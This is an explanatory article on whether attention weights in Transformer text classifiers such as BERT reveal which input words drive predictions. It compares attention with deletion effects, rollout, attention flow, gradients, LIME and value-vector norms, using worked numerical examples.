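# Whether attention weights indicate which input words drive a classifier's decisions

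## What are attention weights, and what does it mean for a word to drive a decision?

Attention weights are numbers between 0 and 1 that a Transformer computes while it processes a text. The Transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It processes a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each attention weight sets how much information passes from one token to another. A text classifier is a program that assigns labels to texts, such as "positive" or "negative" to film reviews. A Transformer used as a classifier computes attention weights each time it labels a text, and anyone who runs the model can print them.

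Many researchers read the words with the largest attention weights as the words that drove the decision. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) raised this idea when they introduced the Transformer for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*, remarking that its attention mechanism "could yield more interpretable models". Other researchers have disputed this reading since 2019, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) found the dispute still unresolved.

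People usually want such a list of words for a practical reason. Tan and Kok (2025), in *Explainable AI for Comprehensive Risk Assessment for Financial Reports*, built an explainable classifier of company reports partly because financial firms often have to justify their risk assessments to regulators. They also hope that explanations will expose hidden bias. Tang, Gandhi and colleagues (2019), in *Progress Notes Classification and Keyword Extraction using Attention based Deep Learning Models*, used attention to extract keywords from clinical notes in 12 medical categories. One of their examples looks like a spurious cue, a feature that happens to accompany a label but is unrelated to it. In a correctly classified orthopaedics note, the patient's name had one of the highest weights, alongside "knee" and "injection". The name occurs in 13 of the 253 orthopaedics notes, so the classifier may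 have learned it as a shortcut. The weight cannot confirm this, particularly as the attention weights in this model do not feed directly into the layer that chooses the category.

### Tokens, layers and heads

Much of the research concerns BERT, a language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced in *BERT* (2018). BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. A common word is one token, while a rare word is split into several, so the attention on a long medical term may be spread over its pieces. BERT also adds special tokens to its input, [CLS] at the start of every text and [SEP] at the end or between two texts. These tokens take part in attention just as words do.

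In the smaller standard version of BERT, each token starts as a vector, a list of 768 numbers that encodes what the token is and where it appears in the text. The vectors then pass through 12 layers, and each layer mixes information from other tokens into every vector.

To do the mixing, a layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and gets three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query of the receiving token and the keys of all the tokens determine the attention weights. The values are what the weights are applied to. For a receiving token with query q, the weight on token t is

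αₜ = exp(q·kₜ / √d) / Σₛ exp(q·kₛ / √d)

where kₜ is the key of token t, d is the length of the key vectors, and the sum runs over all tokens s in the sequence. The product q·kₜ is large when query and key point in similar directions. Dividing by √d stops these products from becoming very large when the vectors are long. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the weights sum to 1; together these two operations are the softmax function. The receiving token then takes in the weighted sum of the values, Σ αₜvₜ.

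The attention weights are shares of a fixed total, so a token's weight can fall just because another token matches the query better. The formula for αₜ also does not include the value vector vₜ, so the model computes a token's weight separately from the vector it multiplies.

A layer performs this computation several times in parallel with different matrices, and each copy is called an attention head. BERT's smaller version has 12 heads in each of 12 layers, so there are 144 weights from [CLS] to any one word, and ranking the words requires combining these weights by averaging or some other rule. Each layer also has a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's vector on its own, and a residual connection adds the token's earlier vector back to the new one, so some information moves up through the model by a route that attention weights don't measure.

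### From language model to classifier

BERT learns in two stages. In the first, pre-training, Devlin and colleagues selected 15% of the tokens in a large collection of books and Wikipedia articles, hid most of them, and trained the model to predict the originals from the context. The model also learned to tell whether one passage followed another in the source text. Neither task requires people to label the data.

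Fine-tuning turns this general model into a classifier. The developer adds an output layer that converts the final vector at [CLS] into a score for each label, then trains the whole model on labelled texts. With two labels, the new layer adds only 1,536 weights to the existing 110 million parameters. Training also changes the existing parameters, including the matrices that produce queries and keys, so a fine-tuned classifier's attention weights depend on both pre-training and the labelled texts.

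Because the output layer receives only the vector at [CLS], a word can influence the label only if its information arrives there. For this reason, *Learning to Explain* (2026) calls [CLS] a natural aggregation point, and many studies look at the weights that [CLS] places on the words. Classifiers built from generative models use a different position. *Classifying American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status* describes a version of Meta's generative model LLaMA-3 fine-tuned to grade patients' health before surgery. The researchers ranked phrases by the attention values linked to the final output token.

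### A worked example

A toy classifier with one layer and one head makes the arithmetic visible. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, analysed a model of this form, in which the score is

f = Σ αₜuₜ

Here αₜ is the attention weight from [CLS] to token t, and uₜ is that token's value vector multiplied by the output layer's weights, which gives the vector's effect on the score. The label is positive if f is above 0 and negative otherwise.

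Suppose the text is "the film was dull [SEP]", and ignore the weight that [CLS] places on itself. If the exponentials in the attention formula are 2, 3, 1, 4 and 10, dividing each by their sum, 20, gives weights of 0.10, 0.15, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.50. Each token's contribution to the score is its weight multiplied by its effect.

| Token | Attention weight | Effect of value vector (u) | Contribution | Score after deletion | Change in score |
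|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.02 | −0.60 | −0.08 |
| film | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.06 | −0.68 | −0.16 |
| was | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | −0.55 | −0.03 |
| dull | 0.20 | −3.0 | −0.60 | +0.10 | +0.62 |
| [SEP] | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | −1.04 | −0.52 |

The contributions add up to −0.52, so the label is negative. [SEP] has half the attention but contributes nothing, while "dull" has a fifth and supplies the whole negative score.

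Real classifiers are more complex. The main features missing from Lopardo and colleagues' model, by their own account, are further layers, residual connections and additional non-linear steps. The toy example proves that a large attention weight and a large influence on the decision don't always occur together, but finding out how often this happens in BERT requires experiments.

### Driving a decision as a deletion effect

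Testing whether attention identifies the words that drive a decision requires a definition of "drive" that does not refer to attention. The usual choice is the deletion effect, which is the change in the classifier's score from removing or masking a word. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016), Li, Monroe and Jurafsky erased a word, ran the model again and recorded how much the log-likelihood of the correct label changed. They also searched for the smallest set of words whose removal would change the predicted label.

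Removing "dull" from the example leaves exponentials that sum to 16 instead of 20, so the other weights each grow by 25% and again sum to 1. The new score is (0.02 + 0.06) / 0.80 = +0.10, which flips the label to positive. Removing only [SEP], the token with the largest weight, doubles the other weights and makes the original score more negative, at −1.04, so the label stays negative.

In the table, [SEP] has a contribution of zero, but its deletion effect of −0.52 is almost as large as that of "dull". This is because [SEP] received half of the attention, and deleting it redistributes that half to the words. Someone who looked only at the size of this effect, and not at its direction or whether the label flipped, might conclude that [SEP] was nearly as important as "dull".

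Deletion has other weaknesses. The rescaling above assumes that the remaining tokens keep their keys and values, but in a model with many layers, deleting a token also changes the other tokens' vectors, so the whole model has to run again. The remaining text may also be unlike anything in the training data. Tan and Kok raise this objection to explanation methods that perturb the input, and they prefer attention partly because it needs no perturbation or extra computation. Masking keeps the text the same length by replacing the word with a placeholder, but Lopardo and colleagues show that the choice of placeholder can affect the result. In their model, LIME, a popular method that scores words by removing random groups of them, gives a word a score near zero if the word's weighted value is close to the placeholder's.

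Redundancy makes deletion tests harder to interpret. If a review calls a film both "dull" and "boring", deleting either word may change the classifier's output little because the other is still there. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) describe the same difficulty with two parts of a network that do the same work, where removing one has a small effect and removing both has a large one. A small deletion effect is therefore weak evidence that a word is irrelevant.

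These are reasons to delete words carefully, perhaps in groups as well as one at a time. They don't make attention a substitute for deletion, because an attention weight is a quantity inside the model and doesn't measure a word's effect on the output. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) makes this point about raw weights in BERT. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) reports supporting evidence from generative models. The words suspected of distorting a prediction received 1.7 to 4.1 times the average attention, but suppressing the most-attended tokens worked poorly. Finding the harmful ones required leaving words out one at a time.

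### One prediction or a whole corpus

"This word drives the classifier" can mean that the word drove the label of one text, or that it matters across a whole collection. A word can help the classifier on average but hurt it in a particular text. Li and colleagues measured the importance of words in film reviews by erasing them, with a positive score meaning that the erasure hurt the prediction of the correct label. For one of their recurrent networks (an older type of model), "best" had an average importance of 4.9. But in a sentence saying that the best way to hope for any enjoyment was to lower one's expectations, its importance was −0.80, meaning that the same network predicted the correct label better without it.

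The average also depends on which texts are included. Li and colleagues averaged over the test texts that contain the word, so a rare word with a large effect can top the list even if it affected very few decisions. Averaging over all texts would rank it lower. Neither choice is wrong. However, a keyword list for a corpus and an explanation of one patient's diagnosis code are claims about different things, so evidence for one may not support the other.

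### Faithful and plausible explanations

A list of highly attended words can look convincing without accurately showing what the model used. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation the judge believes is the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

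They argue that human approval therefore cannot measure faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights would not show which words the model used. *Learning to Explain* trains a small network to turn BERT's attention patterns into word scores that match human judgements. By the same standard, this method aims at plausibility, and its faithfulness needs a separate test.

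Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat-map of word scores as a claim that can be checked by erasure. Removing the top-ranked words should change the decision, and removing the bottom-ranked ones should not. They expect no method to pass on every input, so they argue for judging faithfulness by degree. A method may be faithful enough for some models, tasks or kinds of text but not for others.

Few published uses of attention include a check of this kind. In *Domain-Specific Pretraining of NorDeClin-Bidirectional Encoder Representations From Transformers*, Ngo, Tejedor Hernández and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT-type models on 87,938 Norwegian hospital discharge summaries to predict diagnosis codes for diseases of the digestive system. They chose attention over LIME because it needs less computation and, in their words, offers "a direct window" into the model's decision-making. They then combined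 the weights from all layers and heads for a single synthetic note generated with ChatGPT. The Norwegian terms for diarrhoea, bleeding and Crohn's disease received high attention, and the researchers took this as a sign of the terms' importance to the decision. A doctor would probably pick the same terms, which makes the explanation plausible. But it is weak evidence of faithfulness, because it comes from one artificial text and the paper does not report what happens to the predicted code when "Crohns sykdom" is removed.

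## How are attention weights turned into a ranking of words?

Each of BERT's 144 attention heads produces a matrix of weights for every text, with a row for every receiving token and a column for every token it draws on. A text of 200 tokens therefore has 5.76 million weights, and a researcher has to discard or merge nearly all of them to get 200 word scores. Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022), in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, considered taking the mean of the heads, their product or any single head, and then doing the same with the layers. They also listed four ways to get word scores from the resulting matrix. With H heads per layer and M layers, that makes (2 + H) × (2 + M) × 4 possible rankings, or 784 for BERT. The most common method in the literature averages over heads and layers and then takes the [CLS] row, which holds the weights that [CLS] places on each token.

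### Choosing a layer and a row

Some studies use only the last layer's weights, because the output layer takes its vector from that layer. But by then the vector at the position of "film" has passed through 11 layers that mixed in information from other words, so a large weight on that position is not necessarily a large weight on the word. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured how much the choice of layer matters. They trained a six-layer Transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural, and blanked out each word in turn to measure its deletion effect. For each layer, they compared the ranking of words by deletion effect with the ranking by weight in the [CLS] row. The average rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, near 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in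 the last.

The first layer isn't a safe default either. Mylonas and colleagues tested which options best matched the words human annotators marked. The single layer that most often matched best was the first for BERT but the last for DistilBERT, a smaller version with six layers. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) reports that preliminary tests on BERT-type models suggested that any single layer or head was unlikely to provide plausible explanations.

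In the last layer, only the [CLS] row can affect the label, because the output layer uses only the final [CLS] vector. In lower layers the other rows matter too, because information moves between words before it reaches [CLS]. Received attention, the average of each column, includes these rows but weights them all equally, even those whose information never reaches [CLS].

Another option is the [CLS] column, which holds the weight that each word places on [CLS]. *Learning to Explain* tested the row and the column from BERT's last layer by training small networks to predict annotators' choices from one or the other. It measured the overlap between predicted and chosen words with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1. The row did better for the sentiment of film reviews (0.397 against 0.269), and the column did slightly better for hate speech (0.503 against 0.484). However, the column's last-layer weights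 only change vectors that the classifier discards, so the weights that better matched annotators' choices for hate speech had no effect on the label.

### Combining the heads

Suppose a model has two heads, and [CLS] divides its attention in each head among three words:

| | film | dull | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Head 2 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Mean | 0.375 | 0.40 | 0.225 |
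| Maximum | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Times ranked first | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The mean ranks "dull" first, the maximum ranks "film" first, and counting the most attended word in each head gives a tie. The mean favours words that several heads attend to moderately, while the maximum favours a word that a single head attends to strongly. Lopardo and colleagues warn that the two can produce very different explanations. The weights alone can't show which is better, because that depends on how much each head's output affects the score. The product penalises low weights more than either does. With 12 heads, a word with near-zero weight in one head falls to the bottom of the ranking, even if the other 11 attend to it strongly.

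### Special tokens and pieces of words

Researchers often drop [CLS], [SEP] and sometimes punctuation from the list, since readers want to see words. For example, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) score only non-special tokens in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*. The remaining weights no longer sum to 1, and some researchers may want to rescale them. Rescaling within a single row doesn't change the order of the words, but rescaling each head before averaging can reverse it.

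Rescaling each head's word weights to sum to 1 before averaging across heads can change the ranking. Suppose head 1 puts 0.90 on [SEP], 0.08 on "film" and 0.02 on "dull", while head 2 puts 0.10 on [SEP], 0.40 on "film" and 0.50 on "dull". Without rescaling, "dull" ranks first, with a mean of 0.26 against 0.24 for "film". With rescaling, "film" ranks first, with 0.62 against 0.38. The order changes because rescaling makes the two heads count equally, although head 1 put only 0.10 of its attention on the words and head 2 put 0.90.

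When the tokenizer splits a word, the weights of its pieces also have to be combined. If "unwatchable" becomes three pieces with weights of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.08, their sum (0.30) exceeds a weight of 0.20 on "dull", but their mean (0.10) and maximum (0.12) don't. Summing keeps all the attention the word received and so favours long, rare words. Tang and colleagues keep a whole word if any of its pieces passes their threshold, which is close to using the maximum. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, point out that there is no standard way to add up raw attention over a group of tokens, since the usefulness of one token may depend on another.

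### From one text to a corpus

A keyword list for a whole collection also requires combining each word's weights across all its occurrences. If "the" occurs 1,000 times with an average weight of 0.02 and "dull" occurs 20 times with an average weight of 0.20, then "the" has the larger total (20 against 4) and "dull" the larger average. Totals largely follow word frequency. Averages depend on text length. The average weight is 0.10 in a text of ten tokens and 0.005 in a text of 200, so a word that happens to occur in short texts gets a high average. Multiplying each weight by the number of tokens in its text corrects for this, so that 1 always means an average share.

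One can also count how often each word has the highest weight in a text. This limits the influence of a few extreme values, but it ignores words that narrowly miss first place. If "dull" has a weight of 0.38 in each of ten texts, and some other word has 0.40 each time, the weights for "dull" add up to 3.8 but its count is zero. Tang and colleagues use a less strict method. They keep roughly the tenth of tokens with the highest weights in each clinical note, then list the words kept most often in each medical category.

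### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema proposed two methods for tracing attention in a high layer back to the input words. In one, attention rollout, they average the heads in each layer into one matrix, A. They then replace A with (A + I)/2, where I is the identity matrix. This halves every weight and adds 0.5 to each token's weight on itself, to represent the residual connection. They multiply the resulting matrices together, from the top layer to the bottom, and rank the words by their scores in the [CLS] row of the product. A word's score is the sum over all paths from that word to [CLS], where each path contributes the product of the weights along it.

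In a two-layer model, for example, [CLS] might put 0.8 of its upper-layer attention on "film" and 0.2 on "dull", so the raw weights rank "film" first. In the lower layer, the position of "film" might put 0.9 of its attention on "dull" and 0.1 on itself, while [CLS] and "dull" attend only to themselves. After the adjustment for residual connections, [CLS] has a link of 0.4 to "film" and 0.1 to "dull", and the position of "film" has a link of 0.55 to its own word and 0.45 to "dull". Rollout then gives "film" a score of 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22 and "dull" a score of 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.28, so "dull" ranks first.

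Attention rollout assumes that vectors mix in exact proportion to the attention weights and that the residual connection always supplies half of the result. Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) note in *LIG* that it leaves out the size of the value vectors and everything the feed-forward networks do. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats the output as an approximate description of attention, not the actual path of the model's vectors.

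### Attention flow and Shapley values

Abnar and Zuidema's other method, attention flow, uses the same adjusted weights but treats them as the capacities of pipes. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and a standard maximum-flow algorithm finds the most that can pass between [CLS] and a given word. In the example, "film" gets 0.40 and "dull" gets 0.50, of which 0.40 passes through the position of "film" and 0.10 passes directly. Both scores include the same pipe of 0.40, so they are not shares of a total. Flow also takes much more computation than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow.

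On the verb task, rollout and flow agreed with deletion far better than raw attention did. In the last layer, the correlation was 0.29 for raw weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The gain was smaller against gradient-based scores (0.46, 0.54 and 0.61, respectively). It nearly vanished for a DistilBERT model fine-tuned for sentiment, where the correlations with gradient-based scores over 100 sentences were 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14. The verb task usually depends on one noun, and success on it evidently doesn't carry over to every classifier.

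Ethayarajh and Jurafsky gave a theoretical argument for flow based on the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Each player's share is the amount they add when they join the group, averaged over every possible joining order. Shapley values are attractive as word scores because the shares sum to the whole payoff, players who add the same amount to every group get the same share, and a player who never adds anything gets zero.

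Raw attention weights can be Shapley values only when they are all equal. Shapley values must sum to the payoff, so the payoff here would have to be the total attention. The weights that each token places on others sum to 1, so each token adds exactly 1 to the payoff of any group it joins. All tokens would therefore have the same Shapley value, however unequal the attention they received. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say that a similar proof rules out rollout. They argue that attention flows are Shapley values if all the players come from the same layer, such as the input words, and the payoff is the total flow.

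Their proof also assumes that blocking one token leaves the flow through the others unchanged. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, showed that this is false, because tokens in one layer can draw on the same limited capacity elsewhere in the network. In the two-layer example, if the algorithm runs once for both words, it can send the shared 0.40 to "film", to "dull" or partly to each, and the total is 0.50 every time. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, found that such ties are common in practice, so the original scores are not well defined.

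To fix this, Metzger and colleagues run the algorithm separately for each token, while Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a term to the optimisation so that it has only one solution. In both versions the payoff of a group of tokens is the sum of its members' flows, so each token's flow is its Shapley value almost by definition. Metzger and colleagues call their own result trivial. The larger limitation is that the payoff is attention flow, not the classifier's score. Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that a Shapley value has meaning only relative to the quantity it divides up. A word whose value vector has no effect on the label can therefore still have a high Shapley value of this kind.

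### Adding a separate attention layer

Some researchers avoid reading the 144 matrices by adding an attention layer between the language model and the output layer and reading only that layer's weights. Tang and colleagues did this in two ways. In a model built on a recurrent network, the new weights multiply the token vectors, and the weighted sum goes to the output layer, so a weight of zero removes that position's vector from the sum. In their BERT version, the new layer's output passes through a function that sets negative numbers to zero before it reaches the output layer. They compute the keyword weights separately, by applying a softmax to the new layer's output. A large weight reflects a large output, but how that output affects the category depends on the next layer.

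Adding a layer removes the need to choose a layer and head. The mixing problem remains, because in the BERT version the vectors that reach the added layer have already been through 12 layers of attention. The added layer also changes the classifier. Tang and colleagues' model labelled 97.6% of test notes correctly, compared with 95.5% for BERT without the extra layer, so its keywords come from a somewhat different model than the one people would otherwise use.

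### Classifiers built on left-to-right models

In generative models such as LLaMA, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Only the last token can attend to the whole text, so the ranking uses the last row of the attention matrix instead of the [CLS] row.

Received attention is misleading in these models because more positions can see early tokens than late ones. Suppose each of four tokens spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. The first token puts a weight of 1 on itself, the second puts 0.5 on each of two tokens, and so on. Averaged over all four positions, the received attention is 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06, even though each token gives equal weight to every token it can see. Averaging only over the positions that can see a token narrows the gap between first and last to 0.52 against 0.25. Multiplying each weight by the number of tokens visible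 from its row, before taking that average, removes the gap.

Reading only the last row avoids the problem within one layer, since all four weights are 0.25, but rollout brings it back. Over two such layers with residual connections, the last token's row is 0.26, 0.19, 0.16 and 0.39, so the first and last tokens stand out for reasons unrelated to their meaning. Abnar and Zuidema warned that both of their methods need a correction for position in left-to-right models. Metzger and colleagues supply one for flow, chosen so that equal weights throughout the network give every token an equal score. When *AtMan* (2023) applied rollout to generative models that answer questions about images and text, large artefacts appeared at the last two image positions, possibly because of this position effect.

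### Comparisons on text classifiers

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht compared raw attention, rollout and their repaired version of flow on five classification datasets. They masked the top-ranked 10% of tokens, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and recorded the average fall in the predicted label's probability. A larger fall means that the top-ranked tokens had more influence on the prediction.

| Dataset | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
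|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film review sentences) | 0.348 | 0.322 | 0.371 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.329 | 0.354 | 0.313 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 0.383 | 0.260 | 0.398 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 0.353 | 0.304 | 0.388 |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.301 | 0.249 | 0.352 |

Flow leads on four datasets, mostly by small margins, and rollout does worse than raw attention on four. The order of the methods is less clear in the reverse test, where masking the lowest-ranked tokens should change little. Raw attention does best on SST-2 and AG News, and flow does best on IMDB and Yelp. For Amazon, the published figure for flow is identical to the one in the table above, so it is probably a copying error.

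*Learning to Explain* (2026) compared last-layer attention with rollout by their overlap with words that annotators had marked, which measures plausibility. On SST-2, last-layer attention had an F1 of 0.327, words picked at random 0.258, and rollout 0.133. For hate speech, last-layer attention scored 0.362 and rollout 0.356. In a test on ungrammatical sentences, they scored 0.353 and 0.347, both below the 0.387 for random picking. Rollout has therefore not shown the large advantage on ordinary text classifiers that it had on the verb task.

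Mylonas and colleagues instead searched through all the combinations. For each text, their program replaced each token in turn with a placeholder and chose the ranking that best fitted the changes in the prediction, counting the top words more heavily. On a task where BERT classifies whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it, the usual default scored 0.246 on this measure. A single combination selected on a sample of texts scored 0.453, and choosing a combination separately for each text scored 0.636. Some of that gain is expected because the same measure was used to choose the rankings and to evaluate them. The search also loses the saving in computation that draws many researchers to attention. Agreement with annotators, which was not used in the selection, also rose on this task when combinations were chosen for each text, from 0.411 to 0.500, but the same procedure lowered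 it from 0.554 to 0.511 on abstracts of cancer research.

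## Why can a word receive high attention and contribute little?

In the toy classifier, "film" gets three-quarters as much attention as "dull" but contributes only a tenth as much to the score (0.06 against −0.60), because its value vector has an effect of 0.4, compared with −3.0 for "dull".

A word with high attention can have little effect for two reasons. Its value vector may be short, so it adds little whatever its attention weight. Or the vector may be long but point in a direction that doesn't affect the output layer's score. Suppose the output layer's weights are 1 and 0. A token with the value vector (0, 5) then has no effect on the score, while a token with the shorter vector (−3, 0) has an effect of −3.

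Attention weights also don't show whether a word raises or lowers the score. "Film" pushes the toy score up and "dull" pushes it down, but softmax makes both weights positive. In an example from Lopardo and colleagues, which uses a trained sentiment classifier, "popular" ranks first and "questionable" also scores high, whether the weights are averaged over heads or the maximum is taken. Neither method shows that "questionable" counts against a positive label.

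### Attention compared with gradients and LIME

Lopardo and colleagues derived formulas that relate attention to two other kinds of word score. Their classifier has a single layer with several heads and averages the heads' scores. They trained it on 20,000 film reviews. For one head, the gradient of the score f with respect to the input vector of token t is

∇ₜf = αₜw + αₜ(uₜ − f)r / √d

Here, moving the input vector along w raises uₜ fastest, and moving it along r most improves the match between the token's key and the query of [CLS]. The first term is the effect of changing the token's value, and the second is the effect of changing how much attention the token gets.

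Both terms contain αₜ, so a token with almost no attention has almost no gradient. This model's structure therefore creates some correlation between attention and gradient-based scores, though Lopardo and colleagues warn that this may not hold in deeper models. But a large αₜ doesn't guarantee a large gradient, because the other factors can be small or the two terms can cancel.

The second term also explains the effect of deleting [SEP]. More attention to a token raises the score if the token's effect uₜ is above the current score f, and lowers it if uₜ is below f. Deleting the token has the opposite effect, changing the score by −αₜ(uₜ − f) / (1 − αₜ). In the toy example, this formula gives the same changes as recomputing the weights.

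A gradient is a list of numbers, so it has to become a single score per token. Taking its length discards the sign, just as attention does. Another method, gradient times input, multiplies the gradient by the token's input vector and keeps the sign. The result is

αₜuₜ + αₜ(uₜ − f)(q·kₜ) / √d

and its first term is the token's contribution.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, doesn't need access to the classifier's internals. It makes many copies of a text, replaces a random set of words in each copy with a placeholder, and records the classifier's score for each copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the score from which words are present, giving more influence to copies that keep more of the text. Each word's coefficient is its LIME score.

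Lopardo and colleagues proved that, with enough copies, the coefficient for a word that occurs once is approximately

βₜ ≈ (3/2)(αₜuₜ − α′ₜu′ₜ)

where u′ₜ is the effect of the placeholder at the same position and α′ₜ is the attention it would get in a text made only of placeholders. The factor 3/2 comes from the way LIME samples and doesn't change the ranking. LIME thus compares the word's contribution with the placeholder's.

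The table applies these formulas to the toy text, assuming the placeholder doesn't affect the score. The LIME column is only an illustration because the approximation is meant for long texts.

| Token | Attention weight | Contribution | Gradient times input | LIME formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| film | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| was | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dull | 0.20 | −0.60 | −1.29 | −0.90 |
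| [SEP] | 0.50 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

Gradient times input and LIME share the leading term αₜuₜ, up to a constant, and both rank "dull" first, with a negative score. They differ on [SEP] because gradient times input also counts the effect of shifting attention. Neither is a neutral standard, and Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions. They list LIME among the methods that depend on how the text is perturbed.

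The LIME result assumes that every word in the text is different and that the text fills only a small part of the model's input window, but the formula still closely matched LIME's output for a review of 99 tokens with 71 distinct words. The restriction to one layer is more serious. Lopardo and colleagues have no such formula for deeper models, where approximation errors could build up from layer to layer. They did compare LIME scores with the first layer's average attention in a six-layer classifier, using one negative review. The correlation was −0.424, or 0.672 with the absolute values of the LIME scores. In that review, attention carried some information about which words mattered but none about the direction in which they pushed the prediction.

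### The length of the value vectors

In a deep model, the output layer takes only the final [CLS] vector as input, so a token in a lower layer has no simple equivalent of uₜ. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) instead measures the length of the vector that each token adds to the receiving token's vector. If zₜ is the token's value vector after the attention head multiplies it by a further matrix, the token adds αₜzₜ, whose length ‖αₜzₜ‖ depends on both the attention weight and the vector.

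They ran pre-trained BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages and measured ‖zₜ‖, the length of the vector that each attention weight multiplies. Within a head, this length typically varied by about 22% around its average, and in the most variable head it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Large weights tended to go with short vectors for [SEP], where the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69. The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for full stops and commas, and only −0.06 for all other tokens. Short vectors therefore cancel much of the attention on special tokens, but among ordinary words, weight is almost uncorrelated with vector length.

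Kobayashi and colleagues found that word frequency was more strongly correlated with vector length than with attention weight. They ranked words by how often they occur in BERT's training data, with the most common word first. The correlation between this rank and vector length was 0.75, so rarer words tended to have longer vectors. The correlation between rank and attention weight was only 0.06. Without special tokens, full stops and commas, the correlations were 0.69 for length and 0.28 for attention weight.

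BERT thus reduces the contribution of common words mainly through shorter vectors and only slightly through lower attention weights. A ranking by attention weight alone leaves out most of this reduction, so it can place words such as "the" too high. Multiplying each weight by the length of the word's vector corrects for this, but it also favours rare words, even when their rarity has nothing to do with the label. Kobayashi and colleagues left fine-tuned models to future work, so a classifier might behave differently.

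They also tested vector lengths on a task with known answers, matching each English word to its German counterpart in a translation model. In the best layer, choosing the source word with the highest attention weight gave an error rate of 29.8%, and choosing the one with the longest weighted vector gave 25.0%. Averaged over all layers, using length instead of weight lowered the error from 68.5% to 60.4%. Length is evidently useful, but it can't replace measuring a word's effect on the label. Ranking by length would put the token with the vector (0, 5) above the one with (−3, 0), although only the second changes the score.

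### Attention sinks

A head's weights must sum to 1 even if nothing in the text is relevant to that head. Trained models often put the unused attention on a token that carries little information, which researchers call an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a sink must both receive high attention and contribute little meaning or information for the task. In BERT-type models the usual sinks are [SEP] and [CLS], and in left-to-right models the most common sink is the first token.

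*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) measured attention in pre-trained BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, each with two [SEP] tokens. In layers 6 to 10, [SEP] received more than half of the attention, compared with about 1/64 if attention were spread evenly. Kovaleva and colleagues found heavy attention to [SEP] in fine-tuned models too.

Clark and colleagues proposed that attention to [SEP] is a "no-op", a way for a head to do almost nothing when its function doesn't apply. In one head, for example, the objects of verbs attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. From layer 5 upwards, small changes in the attention to [SEP] barely affected BERT's predictions of hidden words. The short [SEP] vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found a year later also fit this explanation. Clark and colleagues doubted that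 [SEP] gathers a summary of the passage for other tokens to use, because it directs over 90% of its own attention to itself and the other [SEP] rather than to the words.

A head that attends mostly to [SEP] is probably inactive, which is a reason not to rescale each head's word weights before averaging. Deleting special tokens from the list doesn't remove every attention sink, since Clark and colleagues found that the deepest layers concentrate attention on full stops and commas.

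Sinks are even stronger in some large language models. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that almost 80% of the attention in Meta's Llama 405B went to the first token in a typical prompt, a marker for the beginning of the text. They also studied a head in a smaller model, Gemma 7B, that attends strongly to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the marker. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker has the shortest, so the head changes little unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

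Barbero and colleagues argue that models learn sinks because, without them, repeated attention can mix information until the tokens' vectors become too similar. To test this, they changed one word, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread through Gemma 7B. The change affected the other tokens' vectors much more when they removed the beginning marker. The sink therefore limits how much the words influence each other, even though its own content may be unimportant.

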